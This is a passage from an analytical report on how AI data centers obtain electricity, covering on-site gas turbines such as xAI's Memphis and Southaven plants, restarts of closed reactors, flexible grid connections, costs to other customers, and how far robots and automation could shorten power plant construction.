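In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction call for a new approach to engineering design* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues broke American reactor costs down into components and found that later plants of a given design were often more expensive than the first. More than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary site buildings. Workers also installed concrete and steel much more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assumed, up to thirteen times more slowly in some recent projects. Safety rules explained part of the increase, but many delays came from crews waiting for tools, materials or revised drawings.

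### Whether building fast raises costs

Rapid scaling itself does not appear to cause negative learning. The reactors that France connected in its peak years belonged to the early, cheaper series. The final series, which was slow and expensive to build, came when EDF's orders had almost stopped and the design was new. Solar is an even clearer case, since it has expanded faster than any other source and its costs have fallen the most.

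Haste can still raise costs when companies order new designs before they have learned from the old ones. In the late 1960s, American utilities ordered reactors of about 1 GW when they had little experience running reactors half that size. Problems with the early plants then led to changes in plants already under construction, when changes are most expensive. EDF also ordered many reactors before the first had run, but it kept each design fixed.

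The risk grows with construction time. Suppose orders double every two years and a reactor takes six years to build. By the time the first reactor runs, yearly orders are eight times as large, and builders have committed to most of the fleet without knowing how it performs. If orders doubled every year instead, they would be 64 times as large. A solar manufacturer can test a panel within weeks of making it and correct the next batch, so it can double production every year and still learn from nearly everything it has made.

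## How AI data centers have obtained power since 2024

AI companies want electricity within months and can pay far more for it than most customers, so their efforts since 2024 are evidence of how fast a rich buyer can get power today. Most of them have connected to the existing grid. A few have installed hundreds of megawatts of gas turbines beside their data centers within months. Three closed American reactors are being brought back into service, but none had delivered power by the end of November 2026.

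*How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that every major AI cluster except those of Elon Musk's xAI ran on grid power at the end of 2025. Data centers that opened in 2024 and 2025 had secured their power in 2022 and 2023, before the rush for grid connections. Developers have since asked US utilities and grid operators for roughly a terawatt, about twice average US electricity use. Many of these requests are speculative. By mid-2024, the utility AEP Ohio had requests for 35 GW, and 68% of them came from developers who did not yet control any land.

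Power plants that opened in the United States in 2025 took a median of five years from requesting a grid connection to operating commercially, but data center companies typically want a gigawatt within two years, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*.

Waiting is expensive for these companies. Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI cloud business earns $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt, so opening a 1 GW site six months early brings in $5 billion to $6 billion. A 1 GW gas plant would cost about $2 billion.

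### Generating power on site

An *aeroderivative turbine* is a jet engine adapted to drive a generator, and an *industrial gas turbine* is a similar machine designed for use on the ground. A *reciprocating engine* burns gas in cylinders, like a car engine but much larger. A *fuel cell* converts natural gas into electricity chemically, without burning it. All four are small enough for trucks and ordinary crews to handle, unlike the heavy turbines that now take years to arrive.

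The figures for gas equipment in the table come from Pandey and colleagues. The solar row extends the earlier example of a 1 GW data center in a sunny desert, which needs 4.3 GW of panels and 16 GWh of batteries. Its cost is based on installed prices of $1 per watt for panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries.

| | Unit size | Delivery time | Cost per kW | Yearly manufacturing volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
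| Aeroderivative turbines | 30–60 MW | 18–36 months, then 2–4 weeks to install | $1,700–2,000 | Boom Supersonic plans 2 GW by the end of 2028 |
| Industrial gas turbines | 5–50 MW | 12–36 months | $1,500–1,800 | Solar Turbines averaged 0.6 GW in 2020–2024 |
| Reciprocating engines | 3–20 MW | 15–24 months | $1,700–2,000 | Caterpillar plans to double its output from 2024 to 2030 |
| Fuel cells | 0.3 MW | A few weeks to install | $3,000–4,000 | Bloom Energy plans 2 GW by the end of 2026 |
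| Solar with batteries | Any size | About a year to build | About $7,500 per kW of constant load | Batteries for about 15 GW of constant load |

Fuel cells cost about twice as much as turbines, and their cells wear out after five or six years. But the extra $1.7 billion or so per gigawatt is less than two months of an AI cloud's revenue, so fuel cells may still be worth buying if they arrive sooner. Pandey and colleagues observe that suppliers that can still take orders tend to win contracts, almost regardless of their equipment's other qualities.

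Solar with batteries has the highest initial cost, even without backup for cloudy days, but it uses no fuel.

An on-site plant needs spare machines because it has no neighboring power stations to cover a breakdown. A 200 MW data center might install 26 engines of 11 MW each, 286 MW in total, so that it could keep running with some engines broken or under repair. Each spare costs more when the units are larger, but using many small units creates a lot of maintenance work. A 2 GW plant made of 5 MW engines would need 400 of them even without spares, and if each required minor servicing every 2,000 hours, crews would do about 1,750 services a year.

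EPRI forecasts 9 GW of new demand a year. Meeting all of it on site, with a 40% surplus, would take nearly 13 GW of generators annually. The volumes in the table for Boom, Solar Turbines and Bloom total less than 5 GW, and two of those figures are plans. However, the large turbine makers and many engine makers also sell suitable machines, and by the end of 2025 twelve suppliers had each won American data center orders of more than 400 MW. On-site gas could therefore supply a substantial part of the new demand this decade, though probably not all of it within a year or two.

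### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, which SpaceX now owns, has gone furthest in generating its own power. In 2024 it set up 100,000 AI chips in a former factory in Memphis in about four months. The site, Colossus 1, could get little power from the grid at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines and engines on trucks. It rented turbines of about 16 MW each and so avoided waiting for new ones. It also installed Tesla batteries to smooth out sudden changes in the chips' power use.

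By the spring of 2025, xAI's site had as many as 35 turbines, with a combined capacity of about 420 MW according to the Southern Environmental Law Center. A 150 MW grid connection opened that May. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, objected that the turbines had no permits. xAI then removed 20 of them and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. The county issued those permits, which covered about 247 MW, in July 2025, roughly a year after the first generators arrived.

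xAI put the power plant for its next data center, Colossus 2, about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi, across the state line. Mississippi's environmental regulator wrote in July 2025 that it understood the plant's turbines to be "mobile" and "temporary" because they would stay on trailers. It required no air permit for up to 12 months of operation. Installation ran from August 1 to December 18, 2025, and by April 2026 the site had at least 27 turbines totaling at least 495 MW, according to the NAACP's complaint as summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*.

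The plant had grown to 59 turbines by July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, and to 69 by October, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). If the newer turbines were about as large as the first 27, the 69 turbines would have a total capacity of nearly 1.3 GW.

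The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which requires permits for large stationary sources of pollution. It estimated that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and later that the whole plant could emit more than 5,000 tons. The Environmental Protection Agency had rejected the argument for a permit exemption in January, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. But in June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the military relied on xAI's models and that the suit threatened national security.

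Judge Debra Brown let the Justice Department join the case but refused on October 19 to let it end the suit. On October 30 she rejected xAI's motion to dismiss and ruled that the turbines did not count as mobile sources under Mississippi's rules. She had not yet decided whether to order xAI to stop running them.

xAI promised in August to replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger permitted plant, which could take at least a year. The permanent turbines are late, so the state has let some of the temporary ones run for another five months. SpaceX has even begun making turbine blades itself, which suggests that the casting bottleneck now affects a company with plenty of money and a great deal of engineering skill.

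xAI installed 495 MW in four and a half months, while Chinese coal plants take more than two years to build. It saved most of the time by renting existing turbines and starting without a permit, since getting one can take a year or more even in Texas. Other companies can't all do the same because the supply of turbines is limited. The first 27 turbines at Southaven equal about ten months of Solar Turbines' average output, and each turbine one company rents is unavailable to the others.

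### Turbines in Abilene and New Albany

The developer Crusoe used a similar method in Abilene, Texas, at the site it built for Oracle and OpenAI. It installed ten gas turbines totaling 360 MW, less than a third of the 1.2 GW planned for the site. The industry calls this *bridge power*, because the turbines supply the data center until its grid connection is ready and then serve as backup. The site could run with few spare generators at first because it was built to train AI models, and a training run can resume after an interruption.

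Meta's project in New Albany, Ohio, shows how little choice buyers of generating equipment have. The pipeline company Williams is building Meta two plants there, each meant to deliver 200 MW in normal operation. One of them, Socrates South, combines 15 industrial turbines of three models with 15 gas engines. Their total capacity is 306 MW, 53% more than the plant will normally deliver. Identical machines would be easier to maintain, but Pandey and colleagues infer that Williams chose whatever it could get on time.

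### Restarting closed reactors

Owners closed 13 American reactors between 2013 and 2022, mostly because cheap gas had made them unprofitable. Three are now supposed to reopen, and the federal government is helping to finance all three, according to *NextEra secures $1.9B DOE loan for Duane Arnold nuclear restart* (Walton, 2026).

| | Palisades, Michigan | Crane, Pennsylvania | Duane Arnold, Iowa |
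|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 805 MW | 835 MW | 615 MW |
| Closed | May 2022 | 2019 | August 2020 |
| Main customer | Two rural cooperatives | Microsoft | Google |
| Federal loan or guarantee | Up to $1.52 billion | $1 billion | Up to $1.9 billion |
| Status in late 2026 | Fuel loaded, reactor not yet started | Environmental review complete | Licensing under way |
| Planned restart | By March 2027 | 2027 | Early 2029 |

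Palisades is closest to running. Its owner, Holtec, originally aimed to restart it in late 2025. Workers began loading fuel at the end of August 2026 but had to stop in September when a fuel assembly tilted out of position, and engineers spent two weeks designing and building a machine to retrieve it. The reactor now holds all 204 assemblies, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026), but Holtec still has to test its systems and start the nuclear reaction. In October the energy secretary expected a start within weeks, according to WVPE's *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away* (2026). Holtec's contracts require it to deliver power by March 2027. The two cooperatives will take all of the output, according to WMUK's *Holtec begins refueling Palisades' nuclear reactor* (2026), so Palisades will help AI companies only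 indirectly, by adding to the regional supply.

Crane is the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. When its owner, Constellation, announced the restart in 2024, it estimated the cost at about $1.6 billion, or $1,900 per kilowatt, far less than a new reactor would cost. Constellation later told World Nuclear News that the project was ahead of schedule (*NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026).

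Earlier projections had the Crane Clean Energy Center connecting to the grid only in 2031, according to The Daily Upside's *Regulator Helps Constellation Energy Fast-Track Three Mile Island Revival*. In June 2026, federal regulators let Constellation transfer 760 MW of connection rights to Crane from another of its plants, as World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) reports. The transfer may have saved four years without requiring a new power line.

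Duane Arnold is the furthest from restarting. A storm damaged its cooling towers in 2020, shortly before its planned closure, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission intends to issue its licensing decisions by January 2028, according to Iowa Public Radio's *What restarting the Duane Arnold power plant tells us about nuclear energy* (2026). The federal loan alone is up to $3,100 per kilowatt. Iowa Public Radio's *U.S. Department of Energy loans $1.9 billion to help restart Duane Arnold* (2026) reports that Google will buy more than 90% of the power and a local cooperative will take about 50 MW.

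The three reactors have a combined capacity of 2.26 GW. Running 90% of the time, they would generate about 18 TWh a year, or 0.4% of American electricity supply. That would cover about three months of the growth that EPRI forecasts.

Little capacity is left to restart after these three. The other ten reactors that closed in those years had a combined capacity of about 8 GW, and their owners have demolished some and begun taking apart the rest. Among these ten, Holtec has talked most about restarting the two at Indian Point in New York, which total about 2 GW, but workers have already cut up some of their internal parts. Even if all 13 reactors could return, they would meet only about one year's growth in AI power demand.

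Upgrading operating reactors may add nearly as much capacity as the next one or two restarts. Constellation and Google have agreed to a $4.3 billion deal to add 890 MW this way, according to Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates*. That is about $4,800 per kilowatt, well above the estimated per-kilowatt cost of restarting Crane.

### Taking over existing supply

A company that needs power quickly can also contract for electricity from existing plants. In 2025 Amazon agreed to buy up to 1,920 MW from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and Meta agreed to buy the entire output of the Clinton reactor in Illinois, about 1,120 MW, from 2027. These two contracts cover more power than all three restarts combined. They may keep old reactors open longer, but they add almost nothing to current supply, so other customers have to get their electricity elsewhere.

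Keeping old coal plants open has a similar effect. In May 2025 the Energy Department ordered the owner of the 1,420 MW J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan to keep running it, days before it was due to close, and has since extended the order. Delaying a closure reduces the number of new plants the country needs, but it doesn't increase the current power supply.

Cryptocurrency mines attract AI data center developers mainly for their grid connections. A mine runs racks of computers that earn digital currency by doing calculations, so it already has a large power supply, but AI chips need much better buildings and cooling. The mining company Core Scientific has contracted to supply CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, with about 590 MW for computing equipment at converted sites. The Energy Information Administration estimated in 2024 that cryptocurrency mining used 0.6% to 2.3% of American electricity.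 That is an average of 3 to 12 GW, so converting every mine would cover between four and sixteen months of the growth in EPRI's forecast.

Aluminum smelters offer much less power. American smelters made about 670,000 tons of new aluminum in 2024, and at 15,000 kWh per ton they would have used about 10 TWh, an average of 1.1 GW. Even if aluminum sold for $4,000 a ton, a smelter would earn about $270 per megawatt-hour of electricity, while an AI cloud earns more than $1,100, so a smelter would find it hard to outbid an AI company for power. The grid connections of closed smelters can also be reused. A large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, uses one that once served an Alcoa smelter.

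### Flexible data centers and the Duke study

Much of the power system is idle outside peak hours, as it was in the 1940s. A data center could use that spare capacity if it drew less power during the peaks.

*Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, Duke University, 2025) estimated how much new load the grid could serve on this basis. The study examined the 22 largest American balancing areas, the regions in which a grid operator matches supply with demand. It added a constant load to each area's record of hourly demand and calculated how often the total would exceed the peak that planners already prepare for. In those hours the new customers would have to cut back, or *curtail*, enough to keep the total below that peak.

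The 22 areas serve 95% of the country's load. They could accommodate 76 GW of new load if it gave up 0.25% of its maximum yearly energy use, and 126 GW if it gave up 1%, as Utility Dive reports. A cut of 0.25% equals about 22 hours of complete shutdown a year:

0.0025 × 8,760 hours ≈ 22 hours

In practice a data center would usually cut only part of its power use, so the cuts would be smaller but total more hours. It could also use on-site generators or batteries during those hours to keep all its chips running.

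The 76 GW equals 10% of US peak demand, according to Enlit World's *Significant flexible load potential for US grid finds Duke study*. This load would use about 660 TWh a year, or 15% of US supply, without any new power stations. The average capacity factor of US plants would rise from about 40% to 46%, a smaller increase than utilities achieved in the Second World War.

This looks like a very good bargain for an AI company. The company would lose 0.25% of its yearly revenue, or about $25 million to $30 million per gigawatt, while waiting six months for an uninterrupted connection would cost about 200 times as much.

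The estimate probably overstates how much load could connect soon. The Nicholas Institute, the Duke research center that published it, calls it a first-order estimate. It treats each balancing area as a whole, so it leaves out local lines and transformers that may already be full. A constant new load would leave utilities less time for maintenance, as wartime demand did. Fuel could also become a problem, because gas plants generating all 660 TWh would burn roughly an eighth of current American gas production.

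Data center companies have also resisted being required to cut their power use when supply is short. In 2025 PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, proposed a type of connection that would impose this requirement on large new customers. PJM dropped the mandatory version after the industry objected. Many data centers serve customers who expect them never to go down, and companies lose money whenever tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips sit idle.

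Scarcity is beginning to push data centers to accept interruptions in their power supply. Rob Gramlich of the consultancy Grid Strategies told Osmonbekov that by September 2026 some new data centers faced a choice between waiting years for full service and accepting a provisional connection that the utility can interrupt when the grid is strained. In Texas, a state law requires large customers that connect from 2026 onward to be able to cut their demand in a grid emergency. Cutting demand on request seems to work on a small scale. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the startup Emerald AI reduced the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours by slowing or pausing less urgent jobs. But nobody has yet shown that tens of gigawatts of data centers will reliably cut their demand on the hottest afternoon of the year.

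### How far a share of American supply would go

American power plants generate an average of about 520 GW. The number of times AI demand could double using power taken from that supply depends on how much AI uses at the start:

number of doublings = log₂(1 + power diverted ÷ starting AI demand)

Estimates of that starting demand vary widely. EPRI put American AI data centers at 5 GW in 2025, so one more doubling would give 10 GW for 2026. Pandey and colleagues stand by an earlier SemiAnalysis forecast of more than 28 GW for 2026. The table uses both estimates and assumes that data centers run at full power.

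| Share of US generation | Power diverted | Energy per year | Doublings from 10 GW | Doublings from 28 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26 GW | 227 TWh | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 52 GW | 454 TWh | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 104 GW | 907 TWh | 3.5 | 2.2 |

If AI demand doubled every year, diverting 10% of the country's electricity to AI would cover about two and a half years of growth from the lower starting point. Diverting 20% would add less than a year. Diversion can therefore postpone the need for new power stations, but only briefly if demand keeps growing exponentially.

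A short postponement could still matter a great deal in a fast AI scenario. Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* is that the scenario would need about 50 GW in the United States in 2027, close to the figure in the 10% row. A government or group of companies willing to divert that much power could supply the scenario without building power plants any faster than today. If AI systems then learned to automate construction within two or three years, the slow build rates of the 2020s would have held them back very little.

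### Who pays and who gives up power

Diverting 5% of American electricity would take the equivalent of about 15% of household use, and diverting 10% would take the equivalent of nearly half of industrial use. A sudden loss on that scale is unlikely, because utilities generally refuse to connect customers they can't serve reliably. Other new customers, such as factories waiting for a connection, are more likely to lose out first, while existing customers see higher bills.

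AI companies can outbid almost any other buyer for power. PJM pays power plants to be available at peak times, and its price for this rose from $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $333 for the year starting in June 2027, the most its rules allowed. The higher price comes to about $120,000 a year per megawatt, which is 1% of what an AI cloud earns from that megawatt. The same increase is much more noticeable to a household or a small factory.

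Residential electricity bills in Virginia, which has more than 600 data centers, rose by nearly 15% in the year to March 2026, according to The Daily Upside. Pennsylvania's regulator warned residents to expect increases that could reach 10% or more, partly because of data centers. Fuel prices and repairs to old power lines also raise bills, so data centers are not responsible for all of these increases.

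Energy Department official James Danly argued at the Duane Arnold nuclear plant that new customers can lower everyone's rates, because more people share the fixed costs of the grid. This is true when the grid has capacity to spare, and it is a good argument for flexible data centers. The argument is much weaker when a utility has to build expensive new plants and lines to serve them. Utilities increasingly ask developers to pay in advance, so that other customers don't cover the cost if a data center never opens.

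The political response has so far focused on electricity bills. Pennsylvania legislators from both parties are backing a law to shield households from increases caused by data centers, and many large technology companies have signed a White House pledge with the same aim. In Palo, Iowa, residents have protested against the data center that Google plans near the Duane Arnold nuclear plant, and critics worry that it would get priority in a blackout. Openly taking power from households to run AI would probably meet far stronger opposition, and the American government did not do that even for weapons factories in the Second World War.

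## Which steps of power plant construction automation could shorten

Buying up existing supply can power AI for two or three years of fast growth, but after that new power stations have to be built. Robots could speed up most of the work on a building site. They would do less to shorten the wait for turbines and reactor vessels, or the months of testing before a plant runs at full power. Even if crews worked ten times faster, a plant might still take about a third as long to finish, though the crews could work on many more plants at once.

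### The steps and their usual lengths

The table gives rough ranges for ordinary projects. Many of the steps overlap, so their durations add up to more than the time on site, which for reactors is measured from the first pour of concrete.

| | Solar farm (250 MW) | Combined-cycle gas plant (500 MW or more) | Reactor (1 GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and permits | 1–3 years | 1–2 years | 3–6 years |
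| Main equipment | Weeks, from stock | 1 year to make, up to 5 with the queue | 3–4 years |
| Site preparation | 1–2 months | 2–4 months | 12–18 months |
| Foundations | 2–4 months | 4–6 months | 6–12 months |
| Erection | 4–8 months | 10–14 months | 30–40 months |
| Electrical work | 3–6 months | 6–9 months | 18–24 months |
| Testing | 1–9 months | 4–6 months | 9–15 months |
| Usual time on site | About 1 year | 2–3 years | 5–9 years |
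| A very fast project | 8 months | 27.5 months | 39 months |
| Labor's share of cost | About 10% | About 25% | About 50% |

The fast solar project is Kamuthi in southern India, where Adani built 648 MW in 2016 with about 8,500 workers. The gas figure comes from Egypt, where Siemens and its partners built three very large plants at the same time. The reactor is Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 in Japan.

The labor shares are approximate, and the share for reactors includes engineers and supervisors. Labor makes up more than half the installed cost of a reactor's concrete, but only about a third of the cost of its steel. Free labor would make reactors much cheaper and solar farms only slightly cheaper. But a step's share of the cost is a poor guide to its share of the schedule. Testing, for example, costs relatively little but can delay a finished plant by most of a year.

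### What sets the pace of each step

Labor limits the speed of most on-site work, such as driving piles, placing panels, tying steel bars, fitting pipes and pulling cables. Adding workers speeds up these jobs until the workers get in each other's way.

On complicated projects, coordination matters more than the number of workers. Stewart (2022) modeled the delays at Vogtle 3 and 4, two reactors in Georgia that took about a decade each to build, and attributed most of the delay to change orders and human error and little to late supplies. China sped up construction of the same family of reactors without any new kind of machine. According to Alva Energy, a company that upgrades reactors, the first Chinese series took roughly nine years per unit, while a larger reactor in the second series reached the grid in about 5.3 years. AI that found mistakes in drawings and coordinated parts and crews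 might save a reactor project as much time as robots would.

Power plant builders have to wait for large gas turbines and reactor vessels because factory output is limited. Robots in the foundries and forges might shorten that wait, but robots at the power station would not.

Physical processes set the pace of a few steps, and most of these have faster substitutes:

- **Concrete.** Engineers conventionally rate concrete by its strength after 28 days, but crews can usually remove the molds and keep building within a few days. A factory can steam-cure precast parts in less than a day. Very thick slabs are harder, because concrete heats up as it sets and can crack if the inside gets much hotter than the surface.
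- **Large forgings.** The time that heat takes to leave a piece of steel rises with the square of its thickness, so a part twice as thick takes about four times as long to cool. Manufacturers can avoid some of this by welding smaller pieces together. In 2024 Sheffield Forgemasters used an electron beam to make four thick welds in a full-size vessel for a small reactor in less than a day, a job that usually takes about a year.
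- **Weld inspection.** X-ray inspection requires everyone else to leave the area. Ultrasonic scanning lets other work continue nearby.
- **Commissioning tests.** Operators have to heat a new plant gradually, raise its power in stages and run it long enough to find leaks and vibration. Much of the time goes on repairs and paperwork between tests, which automation could shorten, but nothing fully replaces running the machine.

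Builders have long known about many of these substitutes. In the 2000s, the engineering firm MPR evaluated thirteen construction technologies for the US Department of Energy and found that twelve would help reactor schedules. Nine of them, including walls made of steel plates filled with concrete, needed no further research. The plates replace the molds and most of the steel bars, which are slow to install.

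The department has since backed a version called Steel Bricks, along with a method of digging vertical shafts borrowed from tunneling. The shaft method could save more than a year, according to World Nuclear News' *US-led initiative aims to lower advanced nuclear construction costs*, but nobody had yet tested either method on a nuclear project. At the site of Hermes, a small demonstration reactor in Tennessee, builders cast shielding columns in 3D-printed molds and finished in 14 days a job that normally takes weeks, ConstructConnect reports.

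### Robots on solar farms

Solar farms are the easiest power plants to automate because crews repeat the same few movements hundreds of thousands of times. Several companies moved from prototypes to commercial sites in 2025 and 2026.

| System | Field work | Output | Comparison with manual work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luminous | 5,000-panel pilot in Victoria, Australia | 450 panels per shift with two people | 600–700 per shift with six people |
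| Leapting | Nearly 10,000 panels in New South Wales, Australia | About 200 panels per working day | 90–120 per worker per day |
| Maximo | 100 MW in California | 400–500 panels per robot per shift | Nearly twice as many panels per person-hour |
| Terabase, first version | 40 MW on five American projects | No shift figure | Panel and tracker work in half the time |
| Built Robotics | Piles on seven American projects | No shift figure | Up to 2.5 times as much work per week |

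Nearly all of these figures come from the manufacturers. The exception is Terabase's halved installation time, which appears in the Department of Energy's *Putting Solar Energy Installation on Autopilot*, but the department helped develop that system. Luminous and ARENA, Australia's renewable energy agency, planned to publish their field data, which would let outsiders check at least one of the claims.

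The Luminous robot lifts each panel onto its rails, and people then fasten it. It placed fewer panels per shift than a manual crew, so what it saved was labor. The company reports a 3.3-fold gain in panels per person-hour toward the end of the pilot, according to Hava's *Rise of the robots* (2026). The shift figures imply a gain of only about 2.1:

(450 ÷ 2) ÷ (650 ÷ 6) ≈ 2.1

If the technician who comes with each robot is a third person, the gain falls to 1.4. The initial cost per watt was about the same as for manual work, but the robot was improving quickly. Engineers sent it 27 software updates in a month, and Luminous expects its speed to rise from 75 to 130 panels an hour.

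Leapting's robot also fell short of its advertised speed. The company claims that the robot works three to five times as fast as one person, which would be 270 to 600 panels a day. pv magazine's *Leapting robot completes install of 10,000 PV modules* (2025) reports that it took almost ten weeks to place nearly 10,000 panels at the Culcairn solar farm. Setting up and moving between rows may explain the gap.

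Maximo, which grew out of the utility AES, has the strongest record because it finished 100 MW at the Bellefield complex, a commercial project, using a fleet that expanded from one robot to four. Its crews placed up to 24 panels per person-hour, according to PV Tech's *You're going to see a lot more of these* (2026). The company says a robotic crew reaches full speed within weeks, compared with two or three months for a manual crew. But Maximo handled only about 15% of Bellefield's second phase, according to Oitzman.

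Terabase assembles panels and their steel supports in a temporary factory on the site. One line of the second version completes an assembly every two minutes, which Terabase Energy (2026) says is more than 20 MW a week, or about 1 GW a year if the line never stops. Founder Matt Campbell told pv magazine (2026) that he wants to install a gigawatt in ten weeks by running four or five lines on one site. Workers still unload the finished assemblies and mount them by hand. The first version had installed just 40 MW. The second is now working on part of a 457 MW project in Texas (pv magazine, *Spanish IPP deploys automated solar installation platform at 457 MW Texas project*, 2026), and that should be a much better test of whether a line can install 20 MW a week.

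### Working around the clock

Built Robotics converts excavators into autonomous machines that drive the steel piles supporting solar panels. According to ENR's *Blattner Picks Autonomous Pile Drivers From Built Robotics for Solar Projects*, its chief executive claims that the machines get 2.5 times as much done in a week as a manual crew when they run 24 hours a day. A full week has 168 hours, about 3.4 times as many as a 50-hour working week. If the machines ran the whole time, they did only about three quarters as much per hour as the crew, so their advantage came from running for more hours.

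The construction company Blattner has found pile-driving robots useful enough to sign a $75 million contract with Built Robotics, according to The Robot Report's *Blattner awards Built Robotics $75M contract for physical AI* (2026). The earlier projects were solar farms totaling more than 1 GW, but the robots may have driven only some of the piles.

Autonomous machines are spreading to other kinds of site. Bedrock Robotics (2026) announced in August that its excavators were digging without operators at several American sites, including one where contractors must move 1.2 million cubic yards of earth. Concrete and steel work can't start until the digging is done, so faster excavation could let later work start sooner. The company gave no figures for how fast its machines dig.

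Builders in a hurry already pay for night work, so a robot crew would save less time on a Chinese project that runs two or three shifts than on an American one that stops at five o'clock.

### Modules and construction productivity

Construction has a poor record of turning new machines into faster work. Output per worker in American construction is lower than it was in 1970, while in manufacturing it has more than doubled. This is partly because every site is different, so crews start each project with new ground, drawings and subcontractors.

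Moving work into factories, the usual proposed remedy, doesn't guarantee speed. Vogtle's design, Westinghouse's AP1000, relied heavily on large factory-made modules, and its designers expected about three years from first concrete to fuel loading. MPR reviewed four reactor vendors' plans for the Department of Energy and noted that all four schedules were much shorter than any the United States had achieved. At Vogtle, the module factory delivered many pieces late or with defects, which crews had to fix on site. The same modular design went much faster on its second round in China, so the method probably works once the factory and the builders have practiced it.

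### How much sooner one plant could open

Suppose automation speeds up a fraction *p* of a schedule by a factor of *s* and leaves the rest alone. The project then takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* of its original time, so:

total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If 70% of the schedule runs ten times faster:

1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7/10) = 1 ÷ 0.37 ≈ 2.7

Infinitely fast robots would raise the overall speedup to only 3.3 times (1 ÷ 0.3), because the other 30% of the schedule would take as long as before.

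The next table applies the formula to the three kinds of plant, leaving out permits. It assumes that work by crews goes ten times faster, while equipment deliveries, curing and tests take as long as they do now. The division of each schedule is also an assumption, based on the ranges above.

| Case | Months today | Months of crew work | Other months | New total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
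| Solar, short tests | 12 | 9 | 3 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Solar, long tests | 18 | 9 | 9 | 9.9 | 1.8 |
| Gas, turbine already delivered | 28 | 22 | 6 | 8.2 | 3.4 |
| Gas, turbine ordered today | 78 | 13 | 65 | 66.3 | 1.2 |
| Reactor, equipment ready | 62 | 44 | 18 | 22.4 | 2.8 |
| Reactor, vessel ordered today | 72 | 20 | 52 | 54 | 1.3 |

In the second gas case, the five-year wait for the turbine gives crews enough time to prepare the site, so only the work after delivery affects the completion date. Robots that did this work ten times faster would shorten the six-and-a-half-year project by less than a year. Waiting for the reactor vessel has a similar effect, assuming the vessel takes 40 months to make.

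The long solar tests are based on Goorambat East, the 250 MW farm where Luminous ran its pilot. Workers there were due to place the last of almost 500,000 panels on October 3, 2025. The owner, Engie, expected the first power that month but full power only in mid-2026, according to pv magazine's *Autonomous robot module installation trial fast tracks Victorian solar farm* (2025). Engie said construction was ahead of schedule, as PV Tech's *AI-powered robot installers exceed targets at Engie's 250MW solar project in Australia* (2025) reports. Faster panel placement alone would have done little to shorten the eight or nine months between the last panel and full power.

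A tenfold speed-up is also far beyond any field result. If installing panels and trackers takes four months of a twelve-month project and Terabase halves that time, the farm opens two months earlier, a speed-up of 1.2 times. The saving could be smaller because steps overlap. By February 2025, Culcairn had 95% of its trackers and more than half its panels but only 25% of its inverter stations, according to pv magazine (2025). If the inverter stations were going to be finished last, faster panel crews would not have brought the opening forward.

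Better tests and faster curing could also shorten the months outside crew work. If they halved the reactor's 18 such months, building it would take 13.4 months in total, a 4.6-fold speed-up. However, regulators would have to accept a much shorter test program, and they have good reasons to be cautious with a new reactor.

### Building more plants at the same time

A country can raise its yearly additions without finishing any single plant sooner. When construction is steady:

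capacity completed per year = capacity under construction ÷ construction time

If builders have 60 GW of plants under construction and each plant takes two years, they complete 30 GW a year. They could reach 60 GW a year by finishing each plant in one year, or by having 120 GW under construction. Having 120 GW under construction ties up twice as much money and equipment in unfinished plants, and the extra power doesn't start to arrive for two years.

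Egypt's three 4.8 GW gas plants show how much parallel work can achieve. Each took about as long to build as an ordinary plant, but together they added 14.4 GW in 27.5 months and raised the country's generating capacity by more than 40%. Siemens could supply the 24 large gas turbines they needed because the world market was weak.

Solar farms suit this approach best, because panels are plentiful and one site rarely delays another. One Luminous robot placing 450 panels a shift would need more than 1,100 shifts to cover Goorambat, but twenty could finish in about eleven weeks. Binder's first doubling needs about 600 GW of panels in the United States in its first year, or roughly a billion panels. Installing them at 450 panels per shift and 250 shifts a year would take about 9,000 robots. The world already installs about half a million industrial robots a year, mostly in factories, so making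 enough panel-placing robots shouldn't be hard.

But placing panels is a small part of the work. At 90 to 120 panels a day each, fewer than 45,000 people could place a billion panels by hand in a year. Culcairn had 600 workers for 350 MW, and at that ratio 600 GW would need about a million people, if each farm took a year and kept its full crew throughout. Robots that only placed panels would replace less than a twentieth of them. The others grade land, drive piles, dig trenches, connect cables and move materials. Building this fast would require machines for most of those jobs too, or a large share of the country's roughly eight million construction workers.

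Gas turbines are currently in such short supply that more construction crews would not increase yearly gas plant construction. Robots would help more in the foundries that cast turbine blades and the shops that inspect those blades.

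## Materials per gigawatt and how fast mining and refining have grown

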